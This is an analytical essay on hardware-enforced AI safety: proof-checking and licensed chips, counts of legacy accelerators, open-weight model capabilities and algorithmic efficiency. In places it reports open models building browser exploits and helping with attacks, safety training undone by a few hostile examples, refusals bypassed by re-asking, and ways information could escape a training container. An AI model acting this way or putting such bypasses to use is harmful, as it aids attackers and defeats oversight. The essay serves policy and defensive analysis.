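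Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof has no link to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% on another. They give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires the answer to be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 is provably correct. On 687 of the Rust problems, the system succeeded from start to finish in 7.8% of attempts. It had to write the specifications itself, whereas Bursuc and colleagues supplied them.

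Proof-checking hardware would avoid the problem of missing goals, because the specification would come from the chip's protected storage and the program's author couldn't substitute a trivial one. The chip would still accept a program that met a badly written specification. Most vericoding tasks also involve a single function, while a working AI system includes drivers, libraries and compilers with very large amounts of code. But proving that a program stays within its own memory is usually easier than proving that all its answers are right. The results have improved so quickly that it seems reasonable to expect AI to produce proofs of the easier kind for large programs before long.

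### Why a neural network could pass the check

A neural network on a GPU is mostly data. The kernels that run it multiply matrices and apply a few simple functions, and they are much the same whether the network translates French or helps someone design a virus. The difference is in the weights, which the kernels read from memory.

Whether a proof-checking processor could run today's AI depends on its specification. If the specification covers only memory, someone could prove the kernels safe once, and the chip would then run any network, including a dangerous one. The proof would be valid but would not cover the network's behaviour. If the specification does cover behaviour, for example by forbidding the network to help design a virus, the proof must account for the network's weights. Nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model, so the chip would not run it.

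The same loophole exists for ordinary software. An interpreter is a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. A chip that checked only the interpreter's use of memory would let the interpreter run any unproven program within its allotted memory. The specification can close the loophole only by restricting what a program can do with every possible input, which makes the proof much harder.

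Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of this problem because they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. But they still rely on networks to discover the algorithms. Peter McCluskey, who otherwise found their strategy plausible, objected that it seems to make training new AIs on high-end GPUs impossible. Developers train a network by running it on examples, measuring its errors, adjusting its weights, and repeating this many times. Every adjustment produces a new network that nobody has proved anything about. If the chip requires a proof of good behaviour before running a network, training can't get past the first step. If developers may train on exempt chips, the most capable unproven systems in the world will run on machines that don't require proofs.

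### Proving things about the container

McCluskey himself suggested a possible solution. The specification for a training machine could restrict where information goes without restricting how the network behaves. For example, it could allow only the finished weights to leave the machine, and only to a system that tries to prove them safe. He said this kind of security was well beyond his expertise, but he wasn't willing to bet against a future AI providing it.

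Containment looks most feasible when a network learns from a fixed collection of text. The training program reads the text and changes the weights, and it doesn't need to contact anything else. A proof that it doesn't would resemble the memory proofs for packet filters, but on a far larger scale, because the container would have to span thousands of linked chips. Containment is harder when developers train a model by letting it run programs or search the web. They could give it simulated programs and a simulated web instead, but it would learn somewhat less.

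Information can also escape in less obvious ways, such as through how long a computation takes. Some of the hardware enclaves that Lee describes have proofs about timing, but for much simpler processors. Information can also escape through people. When a network fails its safety proof, its developers will want to test it to find out why, but the container is meant to stop them from interacting with it freely. McCluskey thought that Tegmark and Omohundro had played down this drawback.

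A contained network is also of little use without output. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI nobody understands could supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. For instance, a network might plan a drone's route, and a small proven program could check that the route avoids every no-fly zone before passing it on. This is a good solution wherever people can state a rule for the output. It doesn't help much with a chatbot's advice, because there is no formal test for whether a paragraph will mislead its reader.

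### Turning the network into ordinary code

Another possible reply is to keep the network in its container and release only conventional code that does the same job. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this needn't make the result slower. They think networks are powerful because they learn well. Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the error, so a computer can improve the network step by step, whereas searching through all possible Python programs is hopeless. This advantage matters only during training, so ordinary code may run just as efficiently afterwards.

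No one yet knows how much of a network's knowledge can be extracted. Tegmark points out that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at turning its knowledge into programs. If he is right, the method would work best on the systems that worry people most, but it might not work until such a system exists. He and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that some researchers think that would be too late.

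The evidence so far is thin. Tegmark's group extracted a method for adding binary numbers, a task already known to have a short exact program. Much of what large networks do has no known program of that kind. For example, nobody has written a formula that determines from an image's colour values whether it shows a dog, and the best available substitute is a trained network. A program extracted from such a network might consist of a few rules plus millions of unexplained numbers, which would make it about as hard to verify as the network itself.

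Tegmark's own example is a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. He would ask the inventor to write it as code and then verify it, rather than steer the rocket. Rocket guidance suits this approach because physics provides the specification. Extraction could therefore give us proven software for many valuable technical jobs, but not for the open-ended conversation and judgement that people now use language models for.

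### Proving narrow facts about the network

A third approach is to leave the network as it is and prove something limited about it. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car with a neural network for a brake controller, following another car that moves at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which it is closing, and B a fixed rate of braking. At that rate, the rear car stops gaining after it has closed a distance of v²/(2B). So there will be no collision if

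p > v²/(2B)

and the network brakes at a rate of at least B. If the gap is closing at 20 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared, the car needs more than 40 metres.

The proof has three parts, none of which requires anyone to understand how the network arrives at its answer. In the first, a specialised solver shows that the network's output is always strong enough when the inequality holds. The second extends this result to real speeds and distances, because the network works with numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The third uses the equations of motion to show that the gap never reaches zero.

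Solvers for neural networks can also have bugs, and they are too complex to verify directly. Researchers therefore made one solver, Marabou, produce evidence for each result, then built a simpler program to check that evidence and proved the checker correct. This again relies on proofs being easier to check than to find, and it shows that a proof-checking chip could in principle accept proofs about neural networks.

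However, the braking network has two inputs and one output, and a short formula describes what it must do. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a formula that defines what counts as helping a terrorist. Researchers can state some general properties precisely, such as robustness, which means that any input within a small distance ε of a given input produces an output within a small distance δ of the original output. But a robust model could still be harmful. Narrow proofs are valuable for controllers in cars and aircraft, but at present they come nowhere near showing that a general-purpose AI won't cause a catastrophe.

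### Chips that check licences instead of proofs

Most current proposals for safety hardware don't involve proofs about programs. Ma and Forzani (2026) survey them in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. Some chips would run only with a valid licence, or only up to a set allowance of computing. Others would produce reports on their use that an outsider could verify, or shut down on a remote command. Ma and Forzani note that the mechanisms for enforcing limits remain largely policy proposals, without designs that engineers could build.

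Their own contribution is a chip that an authority could slow down in stages. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a GPU for data centres, they cut the supply of various memory resources to an eighth of normal, and some of these cuts slowed typical AI workloads by up to 80%. The extra circuitry would be negligible for a chip of that size. They leave it to others to detect when an AI is misbehaving. A slower AI can still do harm, but the delay might give people time to investigate.

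These chips check who is using them, for how long, or how fast, but don't examine what the program will do, which makes them much easier to design. Verifying a cryptographic signature takes a fraction of a second and works the same way for any neural network, so a licensed chip could run today's AI without anyone solving the problems above. Several of Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestions work this way, including the expiry date, the permitted area and the supply of digital tokens.

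Requiring a signature instead of a proof gives a weaker guarantee. A chip could perfectly enforce a rule that it run only networks signed by a regulator, and engineers might even prove that it does. But the rule prevents a catastrophe only if the regulator never signs a dangerous network, and for now regulators would have to rely on tests to judge which networks are dangerous. Necula's complaint about signed code, that trusted people make mistakes, applies here too. Still, such a signature is the most that a chip could realistically demand for today's AI.

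## How many computers would have to be replaced?

The number depends mostly on which machines count as dangerous. Covering all of them means dealing with the ones people already own as well as new ones. Data centres alone had roughly 30 million AI accelerators by autumn 2026. If ordinary PCs and phones count too, the number is in the billions.

### Accelerators in data centres

The most detailed public count of AI chips is *AI Chip Sales*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Its figures are estimates from revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports, because chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and Nvidia's older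 A100 as about 0.3.

Epoch AI lists sales quarter by quarter from the start of 2022 to the first weeks of the last quarter of 2025. The entries add up to about 20.7 million chips with the power of 18.1 million H100s:

| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% |
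| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4% |

If sales in the missing weeks continued at the previous quarter's rate, the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) also gives around 20 million.

The stock has grown a lot since then. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year. The quarterly entries up to September 2025 total about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, so the same growth would bring the figure to about 43 million for autumn 2026. The number of chips has grown more slowly because newer chips are more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the combined power of 2 million H100s. If other new chips are about as powerful, the world now has a little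 over 30 million accelerators.

These numbers are rough. For most individual chips, the high end of Epoch AI's range is about twice the low end, and its estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Its count leaves out smaller designers, unsold inventory and chips sold before 2022. The calculations below use the round figure of 40 million H100-equivalents, but the true total could plausibly be 10 million higher or lower.

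Computing power can be a poor guide to the amount of replacement work. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20 chips, which it designed to comply with US export controls on China. Someone would have to find and remove all of them, though they make up 7% of the chips in Epoch AI's table and only about 1% of the computing power.

### Who owns them, and where are they?

Replacing the chips owned by five companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

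The remaining 29% was still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put the combined computing power that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI were using at that time at about 6.1 million. In other words, the capacity outside the five big owners was about as large as the capacity behind all the leading Western models. (The developers and the owners are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computers, so a replacement programme would have to deal mainly with their landlords.)

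Some of the remaining owners are hard to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a large "Other" category, and its total for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI also found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. If that happened, inspectors using official sales records would look for those chips in the wrong country. At about $25,000 for an H100, $3 billion would buy up to 120,000 of them.

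The locations are even less certain. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Sites this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI lists 99 of them with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. But more than half of the world's AI computing power is elsewhere, much of it presumably in smaller or less conspicuous buildings.

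The largest sites are also growing quickly. The record for a single data centre was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about a million by September 2026, or 2 to 3% of the world's total.

Most of this hardware is in the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data in which the US had about three quarters of the performance of GPU clusters and China had about 15%. The rest is widely spread, and a 2024 survey cited in the same paper found public cloud facilities with GPUs in 30 countries. A replacement programme that reached only the US and China would therefore miss about 10% of the capacity, or some 4 million H100-equivalents if the proportions still hold.

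### Gaming cards, PCs and phones

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI accelerators. Its count excludes the graphics cards in gaming PCs and workstations, more than a billion personal computers, and several billion phones. The last two figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A large part of the world's population, in every country, owns these machines, and no company or government has a list of where they are.

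Graphics cards matter most here because they do the same kind of arithmetic as accelerators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for governments to halt the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. This seems about right for a PC with a powerful graphics card, but seems to greatly overstate the capacity of an ordinary laptop. At that ratio, 100 million gaming PCs would have the power of 10 to 33 million H100s. On paper, gamers may therefore own about as much computing power as all the data centres.

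Home PCs would be much harder to use together than accelerators in a data centre, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. The PCs also belong to millions of different people. These are good reasons to replace accelerators first, but they don't prove that the PCs are harmless, particularly since running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one.

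### Drawing the line by chip

The simplest rule would cover every chip above a certain speed. A customs officer could apply it by reading the model number, and the owner couldn't avoid it by claiming to use the chip for something else.

Exempting slow chips would leave out a lot of computing power. If the law covered only chips with at least half the power of an H100, it would exclude about 7.5 million of the chips in Epoch AI's table, more than a third of the total. These include every A100, every H20 and most of Google's older chips. Together they have the power of nearly 1.8 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Anyone who wanted to avoid the rule would also have an incentive to buy large numbers of slow chips, as Gomes notes of existing export controls.

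Lowering the threshold would include these chips, but somewhere below a third of an H100's speed it would also start to include gaming PCs, so no speed cleanly separates data-centre chips from consumer ones.

### Drawing the line by cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes halting dangerous AI development and moving large clusters into facilities that inspectors can monitor. It counts linked chips together and sets the threshold for a cluster at 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI chose that threshold to prevent the training of superintelligence while excluding most household and personal use.

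Sixteen H100s would cost about $400,000 at Epoch AI's price, so few people have a cluster that size at home. By MIRI's ratio, between 48 and 160 linked consumer PCs would also reach the threshold, and many universities have a computer room that large. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold. Seven of Nvidia's B200s are already enough, and data centres commonly install them in servers of eight.

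A cluster rule depends on what counts as linked. A company with 15 H100s in each of a thousand offices has 15,000 H100s but no cluster above the threshold until it connects them. It might connect them through a software change that nobody outside the company can see, so a list of machines to replace would have to include the ones in those offices before they were connected.

MIRI's threshold is also about training, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee has to cover any machine that can run a dangerous system. A cluster too small to train such a system might still be able to run it.

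### Drawing the line by total operations

Existing law mostly classifies models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, as Gomes explains, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer then has extra obligations. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives stricter figures for a draft treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² upwards.

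These are limits on training runs, and a slow computer can complete any training run given enough time, so we have to specify a time to turn them into limits on machines. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If it achieves half of that in practice, the thresholds work out as follows. The last row is Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, although some newer models have probably used more compute.

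| Training run (FLOP) | What the figure refers to | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts in MIRI's draft | 2 weeks | 1 |
| 10²³ | EU sign of a general-purpose model | 5 months | 6 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's draft | 4 years | 63 |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of high impact | 40 years | 630 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 2,000 years | 32,000 |

MIRI's thresholds for cluster size and training fit together fairly well. A cluster at the limit of 16 would need four years to reach the banned amount of training, but four such clusters, linked efficiently, could reach it in one year.

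The size of the task depends heavily on which row is chosen. If the only dangerous machines are those that could repeat Grok 4's training within a year, a replacement programme could begin with a list of sites that have at least 32,000 H100-equivalents. The world's 40 million H100-equivalents could fill at most 1,250 such sites. If 10²⁴ FLOP is already dangerous, the threshold falls to 63 H100-equivalents, and the same stock could fill more than 600,000 sites. Better training methods would lower the threshold further because they need fewer operations to get the same result.

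Total operations are also the wrong measure for some dangers. Gomes points out that removing a model's safety training takes so little computing that it falls below any of these thresholds.

### How long do the chips last?

Old chips that wear out would not need to be replaced, but many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI, although the exact figure is disputed. Epoch AI's table includes about 3.2 million chips sold in 2023 or earlier, which make up 15% of all the chips in the table and 9% of the computing power.

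Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because sales grow so fast that the old chips hardly affect the sum. That is reasonable for measuring growth, but a replacement programme would also have to replace retired chips that still work. Companies may retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. According to their specifications, an A100 uses about 2.7 times as much electricity as a B200 for the same number of operations. A cloud company may sell its A100s for that reason, but a group that wanted to run a single dangerous program might accept the higher electricity bill.

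The same caution applies to accounting lives, the periods over which companies spread the cost of their hardware. A chip runs just as well after its value in the accounts reaches zero. The guarantee depends on how long chips physically work, which could be much longer than their first owners keep them.

### A falling share of a stock that stays the same

The growth of AI computing at first seems to make the problem solve itself. Suppose that from today every new chip has a proof checker, no old chip fails, and total capacity multiplies by g each year. After t years, legacy machines have a share of

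1/gᵗ

of the world's capacity. With g = 3, that is 33% after one year, 11% after two and 4% after three.

Growth of that size has happened recently. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. But sales are growing more slowly than they were. The computing power of chips sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Using the latest figure of 2.6 for g, and starting with 40 million H100-equivalents, gives:

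| Years after the rule starts | Legacy share, g = 3 | Legacy share, g = 2.6 | Legacy stock if nothing fails (millions) | Legacy stock if 10% fails each year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 33% | 38% | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 11% | 15% | 40 | 32 |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 40 | 29 |

The old machines' share falls quickly because the total grows, even though all of them are still there. The 10% annual failure rate is only an illustration, but even at that rate the legacy stock would take about 44 years to fall to 1% of its original size. If nearly all chips instead wore out within eight years, the wait would end eight years after the last sale of an uncovered chip.

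One percent would still be 400,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all in one data centre, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month at today's efficiency. A single legacy site with a million H100-equivalents could do it in 12 days. Epoch AI says a lab with that much computing power could instead do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

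The old machines could still be dangerous by then, even though developers with new chips would be training much larger models. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can cause a catastrophe, it can do so whether it was trained on half of the world's computing power or a thousandth of it.

The calculation also assumes that the rule starts today and covers every new chip. If it started two years from now and growth continued at 2.6 times a year, the legacy stock would be 270 million H100-equivalents instead of 40 million. If the rule started today but missed 5% of new capacity, the uncovered stock would grow from 40 million to about 73 million in three years, though its share of the total would fall to about 10%. A 5% gap would not require widespread evasion, since Huawei alone accounts for about 4% of the capacity in Epoch AI's table.

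## What could open-weight models do on the computers left unreplaced?

Anyone can download AI models that are only months behind the best, and a single server with eight AI chips can run even large ones. Unreplaced computers will still run these models, whatever restrictions newer chips enforce. Better methods also let the same machines do more each year, so the unreplaced computers could together become more dangerous even as their number falls.

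### Why nobody can recall published weights

Model weights are a file that people can copy any number of times. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. People can strip out the safeguards and run their copies on private systems that nobody monitors. The copies still work if the developer deletes the original download.

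Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The method worked on both Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI let customers adjust its model. But OpenAI could close a customer's account or change the service, while Meta had no such control over copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers.

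Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that malicious users couldn't misuse an open AGI holds only on computers with proof-checking hardware. An unreplaced computer will run the weights without requiring a proof, so the danger from open models there depends on how capable the models are and how little hardware they need.

### How close are open models to the frontier?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

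Six months is probably closer to the truth. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Even this may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

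The results for hacking are similar. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a longer test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into.

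Later tests don't suggest that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Closed models have been improving so quickly that a lag of only a few months can produce a wide margin. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat them.

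Open models can already do real damage. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Epoch AI reports that each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. These attacks are still far from a global catastrophe, but if a closed model becomes capable of causing one, an open model may be able to do the same only six months to a year later, on any legacy machine with enough memory.

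### What hardware do they need?

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its memory. Each parameter, meaning each number in the weights, normally takes up 16 bits. Users often compress it to 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model's answers slightly worse. The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes (GB), is

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB. The formula gives these figures for three models from 2026, shown with their scores on Epoch AI's index. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025.

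| Model | Score | Parameters (billions) | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Enough hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | about 1,000 | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight H100s |
| Qwen 3.5, large | 146.1 | 397 | 397 GB | 199 GB | Three H100s |
| Qwen 3.5, small | 144.9 | 35 | 35 GB | 18 GB | One gaming card |

(The scores for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, are for the versions that Alibaba runs on its own servers. A compressed copy would probably score a little lower. A model also needs some memory for the text it is working on, which the hardware in the last column leaves room for.)

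A model that needs eight H100s can run on hardware that costs about $200,000 and is half of MIRI's proposed threshold of 16 H100s for a monitored cluster. The world's 40 million H100-equivalents could run about five million copies of such a model. If 1% of those chips remained, they could still run 50,000 copies.

H100-equivalents are also the wrong unit here, because they measure speed, not memory. A speed threshold might exempt slower chips such as the A100, whose larger version has as much memory as an H100, and the H20, which has 96 GB. Both would be well suited to running open models.

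Ordinary servers without AI chips could run open-weight models too. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which a GPU was on average 12 times as fast as a central processor. At that ratio, a job that takes two hours on a GPU would take a day on an ordinary server, which might not matter to a patient attacker. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word they generate. The larger Qwen model uses 17 billion out of 397 billion, which makes it practical on slower machines.

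Running costs would not put off many attackers either. AISI reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus.

Gaming PCs are only a little further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The small Qwen model, released in February 2026, scored between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and o3 from April 2025. This suggests a lag of 10 to 14 months, though the model's score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. Still, replacing only the chips in data centres might delay the public's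 access to a dangerous ability by a year or so, without preventing it.

### How better methods make old chips more dangerous

Someone with legacy machines might also want to train a new model. Better methods reduce the number of operations this takes, and most of these methods work on old chips as well as new ones.

Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 3-fold, based on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. A later estimate of about 6-fold uses scores on many benchmarks, so it also captures gains from training models to reason after they have learned to predict text. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, compares models of similar ability and measures how much less computing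 the later ones needed. Its median estimate is 16-fold a year and its average is about 60-fold.

The highest estimates are about catching up, which is easier than being first because later developers can use published methods and train on the answers of existing models. This is probably the most relevant measure for legacy machines, since their owners would only have to reproduce a dangerous ability that someone else had already achieved. But it is unreliable. Excluding some of the data lowers the average from about 60 to 44. The post also acknowledges leaving out closed models whose training compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, in which case the real improvement was smaller.

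Epoch AI's figures show how much the starting point matters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Grok 4 had scored 147 six months earlier with about 86 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, but GPT-5 had scored 150 with only about 11 times as much. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. At the efficiency assumed in the previous section, repeating Grok 4's training within a year would take 32,000 H100s, and repeating Kimi K2.5's about 370.

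Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at Grok 4's level. The number of H100s needed to train one in a year would then fall as follows:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 5,300 | 890 | 150 |
| 16-fold | 2,000 | 125 | 8 |
| 60-fold | 530 | 9 | less than 1 |

It seems implausible that one chip could do this within three years, so the largest gains probably can't continue that long. But even at the lowest estimate, a list of dangerous sites would soon be out of date. A site with 2,000 legacy chips that is too small to matter today would become large enough to matter within three years.

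These gains can easily outweigh the retirement of old chips. Suppose owners retire 20% of legacy chips each year and efficiency triples. After a year, 80% of the chips remain, and each can do three times as much. Together they can do

0.8 × 3 = 2.4

times as much as before. After three years, only 51% of the chips are left, but they can do 2.4³ ≈ 14 times as much. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, the figure is about 110 times. Here, "as much" means how many models of a fixed ability the chips could train in a given time. The newest models would still be far better.

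More generally, if a fraction r of the chips retires each year and efficiency improves by a factor e, what the remaining chips can do shrinks only if

(1 − r) × e < 1.

To keep the danger from growing, owners would have to retire more than 67% of legacy chips every year with a 3-fold gain, or 94% with a 16-fold gain.

Running models is also getting cheaper. Gomes reports that the price of running a model at GPT-3.5's level fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year. Competition may explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from smaller models and better software, which also make models easier to run on old chips.

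An ability that is dangerous today might be harmless in three years if defences improve. AISI treats the time before open models catch up as a chance for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a critic quoted in the article says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The attacks on Firefox support the critic, because the repairs showed the model where to attack. Software updates also can't protect people from a new biological virus.

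### Would limits on publishing help?

In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro dismiss limits on open models because any group can release weights on BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass it on, so there is no central server to shut down. They expect access to the most powerful models to keep growing and would rather prepare by building secure infrastructure.

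Goldhaber and Omohundro are right about models that are already public, but their argument is weaker for unpublished ones. A group can only release weights that it has trained, stolen or been given, and few organisations can now train a model near the frontier. The developers of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen are well-known companies that a government could order to keep a dangerous model private, but all four are Chinese, so the order would have to come from China. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Limits on publishing would also become less useful as training gets cheaper and more groups can make such models.

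### Is it better to govern chips than access?

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments should put controls in chips instead of relying on restrictions on models. People can copy weights as easily as encryption software, which the US government failed to stop from spreading in the 1990s. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. Restricting weights may also drive users to unmonitored systems and foreign suppliers, and it would take away one of the few ways that countries without the hardware to train their own models can avoid depending on foreign companies.

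Under Gomes's proposal, weights could circulate widely, but new chips would keep signed records of large training runs. They would also tie the most capable models to approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. Each chip would report regularly to an oversight body and lose some of its capabilities if it missed a report.

To support this argument, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 as an example of how restrictions drive activity underground. But the smugglers were evading a restriction on hardware, so others might evade Gomes's controls in the same way. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. The survey concerns workplace bans on public chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights.

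The rule about the most capable models might also miss the leading open ones, because Gomes would apply it to models trained with roughly as much computing as today's frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5 and just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The larger problem is the chips already in circulation. Gomes admits that they will stay outside any such system for a substantial period, and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". Gomes argues that governing new chips is enough because the ungoverned share will shrink, as the use of leaded petrol did when countries phased it out over several years. That is reasonable if the aim is to make misuse harder and more expensive, which is all that Gomes claims. But halving the use of leaded petrol roughly halved the harm, because every litre did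 a little. An attacker with a published model may need only one server, and halving the number of legacy servers would still leave millions available.

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, an online proposal from 2026, has the same difficulty. GPUs would not load a powerful model without a safety certificate, much as browsers check websites for a certificate. The proposal concedes that people could run new models on clusters of older GPUs, though at greater cost. That cost might deter a business that serves millions of customers, but it probably wouldn't deter someone who needs a server for a week.

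Because nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, the author suggests checking only that it is the developer's original version. This would stop people from running copies with the safeguards removed, but recent open-weight models have few safeguards even as released. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder.

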